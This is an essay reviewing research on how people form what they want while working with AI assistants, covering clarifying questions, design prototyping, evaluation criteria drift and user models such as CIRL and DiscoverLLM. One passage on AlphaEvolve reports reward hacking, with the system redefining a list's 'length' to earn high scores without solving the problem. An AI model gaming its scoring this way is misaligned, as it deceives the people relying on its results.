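*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) rewards a question according to how much the answer raises the probability the model assigns to the user's true goal. That goal exists before the first question, and the simulated user reveals details only when a question is specific and relevant. This is a sensible way to discourage lazy questions, but it probably also discourages broad ones such as "What is this essay for?", which may be the best first question for someone who hasn't worked out the details yet.

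*CLAIM* (2026) chooses among possible questions with a method close to that of Hou and colleagues. Several language models respond to the user's request, and a program groups the responses by meaning and measures how spread out they are. For each possible question, a simulated user answers it, the models respond again, and the program measures the new spread. CLAIM keeps the question that reduces the spread most and uses it as training data.

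This measures how similar the models' responses are, not how much the user has decided. If the simulated mourner answers "funny", all the models will write funny essays and the spread will fall sharply. The question about tone then gets a high score, even though the real man couldn't have answered it.

### What developers tell their assistants

The large developers publish rules on when their assistants should ask. In its 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI generally prefers that the assistant answer an unclear request with a safe guess, state its assumptions and invite corrections. It should ask first if the consequences of a wrong assumption would be too serious. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic tells the model to ask for clarification when a request is genuinely ambiguous, and not to assume too much about what the user "really" wants.

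Asking and guessing both work for the accountant, who can answer a question or correct a wrong guess. The mourner is better off with a guess than with a question about tone, provided the assistant marks it as a guess and names an alternative. *Compass vs Railway Tracks* proposes annotated rough drafts that do this.

### Questions that help someone form a view

"What tone do you want?" is a retrieval question, because it works only if the user already has the answer. An assistant can also ask questions that the mourner is able to answer now and that give him something to reason from:

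- Purpose: why does he want to write about the shop this year, and what should the essay do?
- Audience: who will read it first, and did they know the shop?
- A scenario: if his cousins laughed out loud at the story of the flood, would he be pleased?
- A trade-off: if there were room for the family quarrel or the closing day but not both, which would he give up?
- Disappointment: what would make him put the essay in a drawer and not show it to anyone?

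Suppose he answers that his mother will read it first. He may then remember that she always tells the flood as a joke, and realize that a solemn version would sound false to her. The assistant asked only about the reader, but he now has a reason to prefer one tone. Richardson's account of deliberation explains why this can work. The question brings to mind other things he cares about, and he can check which kind of essay fits them.

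A question's effect depends on more than its wording. When the accountant hears "Who will read it first?", he reports a fact he hadn't thought to mention. The scenario about the cousins would also bring out an answer he already has, since he already wants people to laugh.

Some evidence, mostly indirect, supports questions of this second kind. Taylor's librarians relied on asking about purpose. GATE's participants reported that the questions raised considerations they hadn't anticipated. In one transcript, GPT-4 asked about stealing bread from a large corporation to feed one's family. The participant had no objection, but added that stealing for revenge, which GPT-4 hadn't mentioned, would be wrong. The participant may have first drawn this distinction while answering, but may equally have believed it for years.

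The email results also favour concrete cases. GPT-4 predicted users' judgments slightly worse with their written rules than with no information about them, though the difference may be chance. Of GATE's three kinds of question, only the invented examples clearly improved on having no information. People's reactions to particular cases may therefore be a better guide where their general statements are unreliable. But Li and colleagues measured how well GPT-4 predicted people's judgments, so a question could score well without helping anyone form a view, or score badly even though it made someone think hard for an hour.

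Li and colleagues also checked whether the questions had changed people's preferences. For each test case, they compared the share of people who said yes after talking to GPT-4 with the share who said yes after writing a paragraph. The shares were roughly the same, so there was no sign that GPT-4 pushed people in a common direction. But the check can't detect changes that cancel out, for example if the questions moved ten people from no to yes and ten others from yes to no. Both groups had also just spent time thinking about the subject, and writing a paragraph can itself help someone make up their mind.

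Information gain is a poor way to choose these questions because it can favour a leading question over a fair one that helps the user just as much. Suppose θ is the tone the mourner will eventually settle on, and four tones are equally likely at first. If the assistant asks, "Your family would love a funny one, wouldn't they?", he might become 90% likely to settle on farce, with the remaining 10% spread evenly over the other three tones. Uncertainty about θ would drop from 2 bits to about 0.63, a gain of 1.37 bits. A fair question about his readers might help him just as much but leave all four tones equally likely, for a gain of zero.

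Even a fair question can mislead if the assistant takes the first answer as final. The students who wrote down reasons before rating jams gave more weight to the features that were easiest to name. Similarly, the mourner may say that he would be disappointed by anything "too sentimental" because that is what people say about essays on grandmothers. The assistant should test that answer before adding it to a list of requirements.

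Sometimes he will have no answer to these questions either. If the assistant asks whether he would be pleased to hear his cousins laugh at the flood, he may reasonably reply that it depends on how the essay tells it. The question describes the passage in a few words, and whether the laughter would be affectionate or cruel depends on sentences nobody has written yet.

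## Forming an intent by trying things

The mourner couldn't say whether he would be pleased to hear his cousins laugh at the flood, because that depended on the wording, and nobody had written it yet. He could get further by drafting some. If he writes the flood as a farce and winces, he has learned something about what he wants that questions about tone didn't bring out. Architects, writers and programmers have long worked this way, and researchers have tried to explain why.

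### Work that starts without a test

In *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (1973), Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, asked how anyone can solve a problem that lacks a test for success. A well-structured problem, he wrote, has a definite criterion for judging any proposed solution and a mechanical way to apply it. The General Problem Solver, a program he helped write, couldn't start until someone supplied a description of the solution or a test for recognizing it. An architect designing a house has neither. The client mentions a number of rooms and a budget, but most of the goals remain open.

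Simon argues that architects can begin without a full standard for judging the design because they split the house into parts, and working on each part reminds them of its requirements. When they reach the heating, they remember that the house should stay at 70 degrees when it is −5 outside, and for a while they have an ordinary engineering problem. Simon calls such work well structured "in the small" and ill structured "in the large".

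This has two drawbacks. The order of work affects the result, so an architect who starts with the façade will design a different house from one who starts with the rooms. Requirements also get lost, because a late decision can undo one the architect made weeks earlier for reasons since forgotten. Simon quotes an account of the British navy designing a battleship, in which some fourteen departments contributed requirements and the conflicts between them were settled in conferences. The mourner has no such conferences, so keeping a list of what he has decided and why would help him.

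Simon thought that familiar problem-solving methods, combined with retrieval from memory, could explain all this. That explanation works well for heating, because the architect already knows that houses need it, but less well for the mourner, who has no stored answer to whether the story is funny. He can recall things that bear on the question, such as how his mother tells the story, but he still has to decide how much they matter.

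The planners Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber made a stronger claim about public policy in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973). They argued that planners face "wicked" problems, where the information needed to understand the problem depends on the solution one has in mind. Someone who sees job training as the cure for poverty will investigate people's skills, while someone who favors cash payments will investigate their incomes. Planners therefore can't finish describing the problem before they start solving it. These problems also have no clear end point, so planners stop when they run out of time, money or patience.

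Rittel and Webber pointed out that planners mostly can't try things out first. A city can't build a motorway to see how it works and then easily remove it, and by then people have already lost their homes to the construction. An essay can be just as hard to define in advance as a planning problem, but a writer can throw away a draft with almost no harm done.

### What a sketch shows its maker

The philosopher Donald Schön studied how designers learn from their own drawings. His best-known example is a twenty-minute lesson in an architecture school, which he describes in "Design as a Reflective Conversation with the Situation", a chapter of his 1983 book *The Reflective Practitioner*. The lesson comes from a study of architectural education in the mid-1970s. According to Schön and Wiggins, the observer invented the names of the teacher, Quist, and the student, Petra.

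Petra was designing a primary school for an awkward slope. She had tried to fit the building to the shape of the land and was stuck. Quist laid tracing paper over her sketches and instead imposed a regular pattern of three L-shaped classrooms on the slope. "You should begin with a discipline, even if it is arbitrary," he told her, since she could always break it open later.

The land fell by at most 15 feet, so stepping the classrooms down the slope created drops of up to five feet. Quist noticed that this was about the height of a tall child and that the drops could form small nooks. Petra's problem had not included nooks or children's heights, but they were now a reason to keep the steps. A gallery that she had treated as a passageway also became more important as he drew, until he remarked, "in a very minor way, that is the major thing."

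Schön calls these unplanned consequences the situation's "back-talk". A designer makes a change, sees effects they didn't intend, and decides whether they like them. Sometimes the surprise leads them to redefine both their goal and how they pursue it, as *Bringing Design to Software* describes.

Simon could reply that Quist was still relying on memory. Quist compared the gallery to something the architect Alvar Aalto would invent, so he may have recognized a pattern he already admired. Simon himself observed that architects looking at a model notice relations they had missed in the plans. In both accounts the drawing prompts the judgment, and they differ mainly on whether the designer's earlier tastes had already determined it. A transcript of one lesson can't settle that, and it is only weak evidence that the method works, because Quist was judging his own moves and nobody built the school.

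For *Creativity in the Design Process* (2001), Kees Dorst and Nigel Cross recorded nine experienced industrial designers thinking aloud as each worked on the same brief, a litter system for Dutch trains. The designers developed the problem and the solution together instead of settling the problem first, a process Dorst and Cross call "co-evolution". A partial idea for a solution changed their view of the problem, which suggested further ideas. For instance, a designer who noticed how much of the litter was newspaper could make keeping the paper separate part of the task. The study had no comparison group that had to fix the problem first, so it can't show that working this way produces better designs.

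Writers revise their goals too. In *Writing as Problem Solving*, Hayes and Flower (1980) listed five features of writing that they had found by analysing what people said while they wrote. One was that writing can change the writer's goals, but their model of composition included only the other four. A year later, Flower and Hayes made this feature one of the main claims of *A Cognitive Process Theory of Writing*, arguing that writers set goals as they go and sometimes replace even major ones because of what they have learned by writing. Thomson (2026) summarises their work in *the process of writing* and describes a pattern they called "write and regenerate", in which a sentence that isn't quite right leads the writer to a better goal.

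For example, the woman with the unwritten toast might type "You have always been there for me" and see that it is false, since she and her sister barely spoke for two years. She can't use the sentence, but noticing why it is false could lead her to write about how they reconciled. She might never have thought of that subject if someone had asked her what tone she wanted.

Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, argued in *No Silver Bullet* (1986) that clients can't completely and correctly specify a modern software product before trying some versions of it. He therefore recommended building rapid prototypes as part of settling the requirements.

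A client who changes her mind after trying a prototype may have known what she wanted all along. Suppose a shop owner asks for a required "reason" box on every refund. She tries the prototype, sees a queue form at the till and removes the box. She always wanted short queues but hadn't foreseen that the box would lengthen them. The woman who typed the false sentence learned about her situation in a similar way, but she then had to decide whether the estrangement belonged in a toast at all.

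### Several drafts before the first comment

Research on design fixation suggests that a single early draft can narrow what people consider next, so it matters whether they try things one at a time or several at once. Steven Dow and colleagues tested this in *Parallel Prototyping Leads to Better Design Results* (2010), in which 33 novice designers made web advertisements for a magazine. Two groups made the same number of prototypes and received the same amount of criticism. The serial group received criticism after each prototype, while the parallel group made several before receiving any.

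Dow and colleagues then ran the finished advertisements online. The parallel group's advertisements got more clicks per viewer and higher ratings from experts. The group's prototypes also varied more, and its members gained more confidence in their ability. One plausible reason is that people who get criticism of three prototypes can compare them and work out a general principle, while people who get criticism of one mostly learn what to fix.

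Clicks measure success by the client's standard, which existed before anyone drew anything. The experiment therefore shows that novices met a given standard better when they worked in parallel, but it is weaker evidence about whether they would form a better standard of their own. The greater variety is more relevant to the mourner, because he can't react to a kind of essay he has never seen.

Ordinary chat windows make it awkward to try alternatives in parallel. For *Conversations in Space*, Amin, Adatepe and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight people who used chatbots heavily at work. Seven wanted to try alternatives but found it laborious to start again. One described copying everything into a new chat as a "five-minute tax" on each alternative. Another tried everything in the same chat and ended up with "a graveyard of half-finished ideas". A third avoided asking for changes to an answer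 that was 90% right in case the model spoiled it.

Amin and colleagues then built CanvasConvo, which lets a conversation split into branches and displays them as a map beside the normal chat. Twenty-four people used it for their own work over five days. They mostly wrote in the chat and turned to the map to compare or revisit ideas. Some hardly used it, and people were sometimes unsure how much of the earlier conversation a branch had kept. That uncertainty matters for the mourner because if the "sad" branch still contains his earlier jokes about the flood, he isn't comparing two independent attempts.

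### Finding the criteria by grading

People who test language models for a living run into a similar difficulty, because they must define a good output before they can check for one automatically. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) presents EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria, asks the user to mark some outputs good or bad, and then selects the checks that agree best with those marks. Nine practitioners tried it on a prompt that extracts the names of things from 100 tweets.

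Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria after seeing kinds of bad output they hadn't expected, which meant finishing the current round and starting a new one. The same five also reinterpreted their existing criteria. Shankar and colleagues call this "criteria drift". People need criteria to grade outputs, but they work out those criteria by grading. Even the two participants who graded some outputs before choosing any criteria kept refining their criteria afterwards.

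Two participants had a rule that every extracted item must be a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted to require only that most items be proper nouns. A list of nine names and the word "coffee" would fail the original rule but pass the new one. These participants may have decided that they didn't mind the occasional mistake, or they may have lowered their expectations to suit the model. One could find out by showing them a model that returns only proper nouns and asking whether they would now insist on "all".

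Other additions look more like reminders. In *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026), which tested a scoring tool called Attune, one participant read some cases and then added the patient's age to a criterion for blood loss, because losing blood is more serious for a child. They very likely knew this already, and the cases brought it to mind, much as the heating does for Simon's architect.

The hashtag example in the EvalGen study comes closest to unformed intent. Every participant had a rule against hashtags in the output. One noticed that some outputs turned "#Nike" into "Nike" and had to work out whether that was acceptable. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," this participant said. Another didn't want "Nike" extracted from a hashtag at all, while a third wanted the name without the symbol. Their original rule was compatible with both answers. For anyone who had no view beforehand, the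 criterion was still unformed and could be completed either way.

What people decide they want can depend on which outputs they happen to see. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) found that some of people's earlier concerns became less prominent once they reviewed outputs, perhaps because the examples narrowed their attention. It raises the question of whether criteria drift is genuine or whether people are "overfitting", a machine-learning term for learning a rule that fits the examples at hand but fails on others. A user can check by writing down the criteria after one batch and applying them to a new batch from a differently worded prompt. If a rule such as "no rhetorical questions" makes no sense for the new drafts, it was probably a reaction to the old ones.

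Applying a criterion can also reveal that its wording is wrong. In *iRULER* (2026), people wrote their own scoring guides and tried them on samples of writing, which exposed logical flaws and vague descriptions in the guides. According to the study, these people checked the tool's scores against their "internal standards". Many of them may therefore have been more like the editor, who has a standard and needs better words for it.

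Shankar and colleagues conclude that nobody can completely determine the criteria before judging outputs. Their evidence is weak for such a general claim, since it comes from nine people working on a task the researchers supplied, and some criteria, such as a word limit, don't need any examples. But the study does show how records of people's judgments can mislead. One participant twice gave an output a bad grade only to stay consistent with earlier grades. Anyone who analysed those grades later would think the participant's standard had stayed the same, when it had changed. A tool can reduce this problem by letting people revise old grades, and several participants were glad to do so.

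### Eleven mathematicians and 2,300 experiments

*Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, from Google DeepMind, is the most detailed study of people refining their goals by experimenting with an AI system. It describes people alternating between "intentmaking", which is discovering, framing and refining a problem by working with the system, and "sensemaking", which is interpreting what the system returns.

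To use the system, AlphaEvolve, a mathematician supplies a description of the problem, a simple starting program and an evaluation function, code that scores any proposed solution. Language models then rewrite the program many thousands of times, building on the versions that score well. AlphaEvolve can't alter the evaluation function, so the mathematician has to define a good answer in code before the search begins.

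The researchers spent nine months developing an interface with experts inside the company. They then gave 11 mathematicians from universities in the US and Europe access to it for three months. These mathematicians chose their own research problems in combinatorics, geometry and probability. They set up more than 2,300 experiments, an average of about 209 each, and published several papers on what they found.

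A full experiment can run for days, so the interface lets the user do a short trial first. An assistant turns a rough description into a complete setup, and the user runs the code once and looks at the scores and pictures. A second program checks for known mistakes. Suppose a full run takes 72 hours, and 40% of setups contain a flaw that a ten-minute test would expose (both figures are invented). The test would then save an average of about 29 hours per setup (0.4 × 72).

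The mathematicians relied heavily on this stage. Most typed only a brief description at first. One chose not to think for long about the goal, expecting it to be "easier to see what it guessed and then try and correct it". Even after testing, they usually ran more than one experiment on a problem. One participant's log shows a series of short runs on a single question, with changes to the setup between them, before any run that lasted several days.

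One exchange shows what they changed. A mathematician wanted to slice every edge of a geometric object with as few hyperplanes (flat cuts in a space of many dimensions) as possible. AlphaEvolve made no progress because its score gave no credit for coming close. The mathematician suggested giving credit for slicing most of the edges, but pointed out that slicing 99% of them is a very different problem from slicing them all. A member of the team proposed a high penalty for each missed edge. One simple version of such a score, where lower is better, is

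score = number of hyperplanes + *w* × number of missed edges

Suppose six hyperplanes slice every edge, for a score of 6, and five miss a single edge. If *w* is 0.1, the five get a better score, 5.1, even though they don't solve the problem. If *w* is 2, they score 7, which is worse than 6 but still far better than the 25 for five hyperplanes that miss ten edges, so the score improves as the search gets closer to a solution.

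AlphaEvolve also often found ways to get a high score without solving the problem, which researchers call reward hacking. In one case, it created a new kind of list and redefined its "length". After each loophole, the user had to spell out something they had taken for granted.

In both examples, the mathematician's goal stayed the same and only its specification improved, so these are cases of underspecification. From the start, they wanted every edge sliced and would never have accepted a list with a false length. The study distinguishes experiments that teach users about their problem from those that teach them how the system behaves. It also reports that the company's experts typically started with a clear mathematical objective, and that the outside mathematicians often knew what answer they wanted.

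Some of the behaviour comes closer to forming an intent. One participant left an experiment running after it had found good solutions, to see whether simpler ones would emerge. Simplicity may have become a goal only then, though many mathematicians value it anyway. Others tried ideas they would otherwise have lacked the confidence to spend time on. An afternoon's experiment can change which theorem someone wants to prove if it makes a neglected question look promising. But the study has no count of how often participants replaced one question with another.

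The study also calls for caution because the people who built the tool ran it, interviewed the users and interpreted the interviews. The mathematicians had help with their first question and could message the team at any time. They faced no strict limits on computing costs, which makes it much easier to run 200 experiments. The study had no comparison group. A program can score a mathematical construction automatically, and the researchers acknowledge that other methods may be necessary where results are harder to verify. This may apply to the mourner, who can't yet write a function to evaluate his essay.

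The complaints about the tool reported in the study do apply to him. After dozens of slightly different experiments, users couldn't remember how each one differed, and one user asked for a tree showing every modification. The assistant also sometimes broke working code when asked for a small change. Anyone who explores by making many versions needs to know what each was for and be able to return to it.

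### A working procedure and its limits

The practices in these fields differ, but a person with an unformed intent can combine them into one procedure. For the mourner, it might go as follows:

1. He asks for four openings of about 80 words each, which gives him 320 words to read, compared with 3,200 for four full essays.
2. He makes sure that they differ on something important. One tells the flood as a farce, one describes the shop's last day, one uses his grandmother's voice and one simply lists what was on the shelves.
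3. He reads all four before commenting, notes which he would be ashamed to show his mother, and then points to the words that caused the reaction.
4. He writes down what he now thinks the essay needs, and uses the next four openings to test it.

Perhaps he dislikes the farce but is surprised to be moved by the list, so he writes a rule, "no jokes; let the objects do the work". He includes a funny list in the next batch anyway, and likes it very much. He realises that he objects only to laughing at his grandmother's panic, not to humour in general. He might never have found that out if he had given the model his first rule and asked for a full essay.

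He should react before he explains, because people who analyse their reasons too early tend to favour the features that are easiest to name. Some developers now train assistants to offer varied options without being asked, so he would not need to think of the four openings himself.

Deciding when to stop is harder, as Rittel and Webber found with planning. A reasonable rule is to stop when two batches in a row leave the list of criteria unchanged. But language models tend to repeat themselves, so the list may be stable only because the drafts are alike. At least one of those batches should therefore contain something he would never have requested. He may also lose track of early requirements, as Simon's architects do, so he should check the finished essay against his whole list and decide whether he has abandoned any of them on purpose.

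Rough attempts can mislead him too. If the farce has bad jokes, he may reject the idea of a funny essay when he has only learned that this one wasn't funny. Two versions of each approach would give him a better chance of telling whether the problem is the idea or the attempt. Models and rehearsals also leave things out. Simon notes that Frank Lloyd Wright's roofs often leaked, and that New York's air changed the colour of the Seagram Building in a way nobody had predicted.

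Trying things out is least useful when a single attempt takes a lot of time or money, or can't be undone. The woman can read six toasts aloud in her kitchen to find out which ones she can read without laughing, and she can try them on a friend. But she can't try them on her sister, whose reaction matters most, and she will give the toast only once. Trying out toasts helps her work out what she wants to say, but she still has to guess how her sister will react.

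Forming an intent by trying things also depends on getting a reaction. A man who writes a letter for his children to open after his death will never learn how they read it, so he can use only his own response and perhaps that of someone who knows them. Sometimes the writer has no response either. If the mourner finds the twelfth opening no better or worse than the first, he may be tired or not ready to write about his grandmother. Either way, four more openings are unlikely to help, and he would probably do better to ring his mother and ask her about the flood.

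## Models of a user who is still learning what they want

An assistant meant to help the mourner try things needs thousands of conversations to train on, more than he can supply. Developers therefore train it with a model of the user, a set of rules for what the user knows, what they can say and how they react to a draft. If the rules give every user a settled standard, the assistant learns to look for one. Three models published between 2016 and 2026 differ in how much the user knows at the start, but in all three, what the user will eventually want is set before the conversation starts.

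### A person who knows and a machine that doesn't

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced the standard formal model of a machine helping a person. Inverse reinforcement learning means working out what someone wants from what they do, usually assuming that they act well by their own standard. In the cooperative version, a human and a robot play a game in which both receive the same reward, which depends on a quantity θ that describes what the human wants. The human learns θ at the start, and it never changes. The robot begins with a probability for each possible θ and updates these probabilities by watching the human.

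In their example, she needs paperclips and staples, and θ is a number between 0 and 1:

reward = θ × paperclips + (1 − θ) × staples

She goes first and can make two items in any combination. The robot then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so she likes staples very slightly more. If she considers only the value of what she makes herself, she makes two staples, worth 1.02 to her, instead of one of each, worth 1. A robot that assumes she made what she likes best then infers that θ is below a half and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. She gives up 0.02 to gain 4.1. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that in the best joint strategy she makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55. Someone who wants help should therefore sometimes act to teach the helper what she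 wants, even if that is slightly worse for her at the time.

The accountant can do this, for example by asking for a broader joke than he would like, so that the assistant can't miss that he wants the essay to be funny. The mourner can't do this, because choosing the right signal requires knowing θ.

The mathematics also relies on her knowing what she wants. Games in which two players each know something the other doesn't are generally very hard to solve. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reduce theirs to a much easier problem with a single decision-maker, which works because θ is the only thing the robot can't see. If she were still learning what she liked, the robot would also have to keep track of everything she had noticed so far.

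### A person who learns by trying

Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, dropped the assumption that the person knows. Their example is someone who experiments with ways of arranging a desk while a robot tries to help. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". In the ordinary bandit problem, a player faces several arms with unknown average payoffs and has to find the best one without wasting too many pulls on the others. The assistive version adds a robot, and each round has three steps:

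1. The human suggests an arm, based on the payoffs she has received so far.
2. The robot sees her suggestion and pulls an arm, which may be a different one.
3. The human sees which arm it was and receives the payoff. The robot never sees the payoff.

The payoff represents how much she likes the result. The measure of failure is regret, the total shortfall compared with pulling the best arm every time:

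regret = Σ (μ* − μₐ)

where μ* is the average payoff of the best arm, μₐ is that of the arm the robot pulled, and the sum runs over all the rounds.

Suppose the mourner reads one opening a day. Plain openings please him half the time, and he knows this. Wry ones would please him 80% of the time, but he hasn't read any. The first wry one he tries doesn't please him, which happens with one in five. If he always asks for whichever kind has pleased him more often so far, he will ask for plain openings from then on, and an assistant that supplies whatever he requests most often will keep supplying them. He never learns that he would like wry openings more, and he misses an average of 0.3 pleasing openings a day, or about 15 over 50 days.

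Chan and colleagues prove that this combination of learner and assistant can get stuck forever. The same assistant works very well for someone who already knows what they like and makes only occasional mistakes, because copying that person's most frequent request keeps the total loss below a fixed limit, however long the game lasts.

To help a learner, the robot has to explore for her. Chan and colleagues describe a method that works if she most often suggests the arm with the best record so far. The robot usually follows her most frequent suggestion, but it also pulls every arm from time to time, less and less often, whatever she suggests. She then sees enough pulls of each arm to learn its value, and the exceptions become too rare to matter. In the mourner's case, the model would occasionally write a wry opening that he hadn't asked for.

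Their most surprising result is that a worse learner can be easier to help. Someone who follows "win-stay, lose-shift" sticks with an arm after a success and switches at random after a failure. Alone, she does poorly because she abandons the best arm every time it fails. But the robot can tell from her next choice exactly whether the last round succeeded. In simulations with four arms and 50 rounds, the assisted version had an average regret of 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best learner working alone. So a user who says "no, something else" whenever a draft disappoints her may be easier to help than one who weighs all her impressions before answering.

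Chan and colleagues also put a lower limit on how much the person has to convey. If there are N arms and the robot pulls a wrong one with probability of at most f, her suggestions must carry at least

(1 − f) × log₂ N − 1

bits of information about which arm is best. For 16 kinds of essay and an error rate of 10%, that is 2.6 bits. A user who only ever says "not quite right" may never convey that much.

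In the simulations, the robot's help could raise or lower a learner's payoff, depending on how the robot modeled the learner. One simulated learner usually chose the arm with the best record and sometimes experimented. The robot's help raised her total payoff over 50 rounds by 2.13 when the robot had the correct model of how she learned, but lowered it by 3.95 when the robot assumed that she already knew what she wanted. For four of the five kinds of learner tested, help based on that assumption was worse than no help. Help based on a mistaken model of how the person learned could also do harm.

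All five learners were short programs, and Chan and colleagues acknowledge that real people may behave differently. A later variant, *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings* (2021), lets the robot see how variable each arm's payoffs are, so it only has to learn how the person values different rewards.

More important here, the average payoffs are fixed before the first pull. Wry openings please the mourner 80% of the time whether he has just read ten solemn ones or none. What he knows about his taste changes from round to round, but the taste itself doesn't, so in the argument about whether people find or make their wants, this is a model of finding them.

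### A user who can voice only what they have discovered

The person in the bandit game can always suggest any arm, but in a conversation the mourner may be unable to name the kind of opening he would like. *DiscoverLLM*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, builds this limit into its simulated users.

At turn t, the user has an intent state Iₜ, the set of requirements discovered so far. Around it lies R(Iₜ), the refinements the user has not formed but could adopt. A response engages a refinement if it asks about it directly or displays something that satisfies it. The user then adopts every refinement that the response r engaged:

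Iₜ₊₁ = Iₜ ∪ {x in R(Iₜ) : r engages x}

If the response engages nothing, the state stays as it was. The user can talk only about what is already in Iₜ.

The example in *DiscoverLLM* is a user who asks for a poem with an animal in it. Behind that request are the refinements "a pet" and, once the user has discovered that one, "a cat" and "indoors". A conversation might go like this (the assistant's responses are invented):

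| Assistant's response | What the user discovers | What the user can now say |
|---|---|---|
| Asks "What type of animal?" | Nothing | "Not sure, just an animal" |
| Writes a poem about a dog | A pet | "Maybe another type of pet?" |
| Asks "What type of pet?" | Nothing | "I don't know, a different one" |
| Offers a goldfish, a parrot and a cat on an indoor windowsill | A cat, indoors | "The cat, and keep it indoors" |

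The user doesn't want the dog, but because it is a pet, they learn from it that they want a pet. Asking "What type of pet?" fails because it doesn't mention cats, while "Would you like a cat?" would have worked.

Near misses also help the user form a requirement. Each unformed requirement has a random threshold between 0 and 1, and each related alternative the user sees adds 0.25 towards it. Suppose the threshold for "a cat" is 0.6. A draft that offers a rabbit and a dog adds 0.5, and a hamster in the next draft takes the total past the threshold. "A cat" then becomes an emerging intent, which the user can hint at but can't yet state. The threshold resets to 0.6, and the user must see enough further alternatives to reach it again, or see a cat in a draft, before they can ask for one. This is a sensible addition, because people do seem to learn from seeing what they don't want.

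The program can add more requirements in one turn than the formula can. If the first poem is about a cat indoors, the formula adds only "a pet", because the other two requirements aren't available until the user has discovered that one. The program continues down the list and can add all three at once. A lucky draft can therefore take a simulated user from a vague wish to a detailed one in a single turn, while the mourner might need several days to form a view on the same draft.

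### Working backwards from a finished text

The researchers took each simulated user's hidden requirements from an existing story, news article or drawing. A language model listed the requirements that the piece satisfies, then made each one more general in stages, so that "tabby cat" became "cat" and then "pet". It arranged the results as trees with the general requirements at the top. An average piece yielded about 27 requirements in five or six trees. The simulated user starts with a few requirements from the top and writes a short request based on them.

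The researchers had 38 people check 314 pairs of a requirement and its supposed refinement. In 85.7% of pairs, the two concerned the same aspect of the work, and in 85.1% of those, the refinement was more specific. About 27% of pairs therefore failed one of the checks. The paper argues that such flaws affect all the models it compares in the same way. That is reasonable for ranking the models, but it doesn't make the trees represent a person more accurately.

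Building the trees this way also assumes that people form specific wants by adding detail to general ones. In the architecture lesson Schön analysed, Petra's design for a school gained nooks because of a slope and a row of steps. A tree built from the finished drawings would represent the nooks as something Petra had wanted from the start but had not yet discovered.

With a tree in place, the researchers can score each response:

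reward = number of newly discovered requirements − length penalty

The penalty is zero up to a set length, which is 250 tokens (the small pieces in which models read and write text) in most of the training. Beyond that length, it rises by 0.001 per token to a maximum of 1. An 850-token response that leads to two discoveries earns 2 − 0.6 = 1.4. Because the penalty can't exceed 1, a single discovery is always enough to offset it.

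GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1, the latter with instructions to explore, then each answered the simulated user at every turn. The conversation continued from the higher-scoring answer, for five turns in all. The researchers made about 1,500 such conversations, split equally among stories, articles and drawings, and used them to train two small open models, the eight-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen3. Some versions were trained to imitate the better answers. Others were trained with direct preference optimization, which used the pairs to make the better answer more likely relative to the worse one, and some received both kinds of training in turn. Some Qwen3 versions were also trained by conversing with simulated users directly.

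### What the training changed

The main result is a discovery score, which is the share of the tree's requirements that users discovered with a model, excluding those they discovered with every model under comparison and those they discovered with none. Suppose a user has 27 hidden requirements, of which every model brings out the same 5 and no model brings out another 7, leaving 15. A model that brings out 13 in total scores (13 − 5)/15, or 53%, rather than 13/27. The score therefore depends partly on which other models are in the comparison.

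For Llama on drawings (SVG files, which describe a picture in code), the scores were:

| Version of Llama 3.1 | Discovery score |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 45.6 |
| Untrained, with instructions to help the user discover what they want | 40.0 |
| CollabLLM | 43.0 |
| Trained on the better answers, then on pairs | 51.6 |

The instructions backfired with Llama because it mainly asked clarifying questions, which the simulated users couldn't answer. CollabLLM did poorly for the same reason. Qwen3, given the same instructions, offered concrete options, and its score for stories rose from 35.2 to 39.0.

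In the simulation, a clarifying question fails by rule unless it mentions one of the hidden requirements. Asking broadly about purpose or audience might have reminded the mourner that his mother tells the story of the flood as a joke, but a question that broad does nothing for a simulated user. The scores therefore show that the trained models learned to work within the rule, but can't show that such questions fail with people.

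The simulation also favours responses that list many options. A response counts as engaging a requirement if any one of its options does, so a list of ten animals that includes a cat works as well as a cat alone, apart from the length penalty. The simulated user doesn't get tired or confused by the other nine animals.

The clearest change was in the models' behavior. A language model labeled each turn as offering either a single version or several possibilities. When the untrained Qwen3 wrote stories, 91% of the runs of three consecutive turns contained only single versions, as when the mourner gets four versions of the same essay. Training by imitation alone overcorrected, and 43% of the runs consisted entirely of options or questions. Models with further training mixed the two kinds of turn, and the most balanced one had the highest discovery score. In one example, a simulated user asked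 for a story about a corporate fugitive who is secretly the company's chief executive, but felt vaguely unsure about the setting. The untrained model made small changes to its draft, while the trained one offered three directions, from which the user picked up "cyberpunk" and "stolen tech".

The paper's summary reports task performance more than 10% higher and conversations up to 40% shorter. These are relative gains, and the 13.2% gain on drawings is a rise of six points. For each measure, the paper compares the best of three or four trained versions with the best alternative, so no single version achieved all the gains. For stories, the Llama version with the highest discovery score (42.4) scored 32.9 on engagement with the user. The version trained only by imitation scored 92.3 on engagement and 40.7 on discovery.

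Training did not always help. On articles, the best trained Llama only matched the best untrained one on discovery, although it used 11.4% fewer tokens. Models trained on stories and tested on other kinds of work did better on travel plans and research abstracts but slightly worse than CollabLLM on code for charts (58.8 against 59.4). On drawings, Qwen3 scored 42.6 with both kinds of training and 47.0 without any.

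Discovering more requirements also did not always mean satisfying more of them. At the end of each conversation, the researchers asked for a finished piece and had a language model check it against the most detailed requirements. The highest score for any version in any of the three areas was 38.8%. For stories, the Llama version that discovered the most requirements scored 28.4%, while the one trained by imitation scored 33.4%. Five turns is a short conversation for 27 requirements, and the researchers also blame language models for producing options that are too similar.

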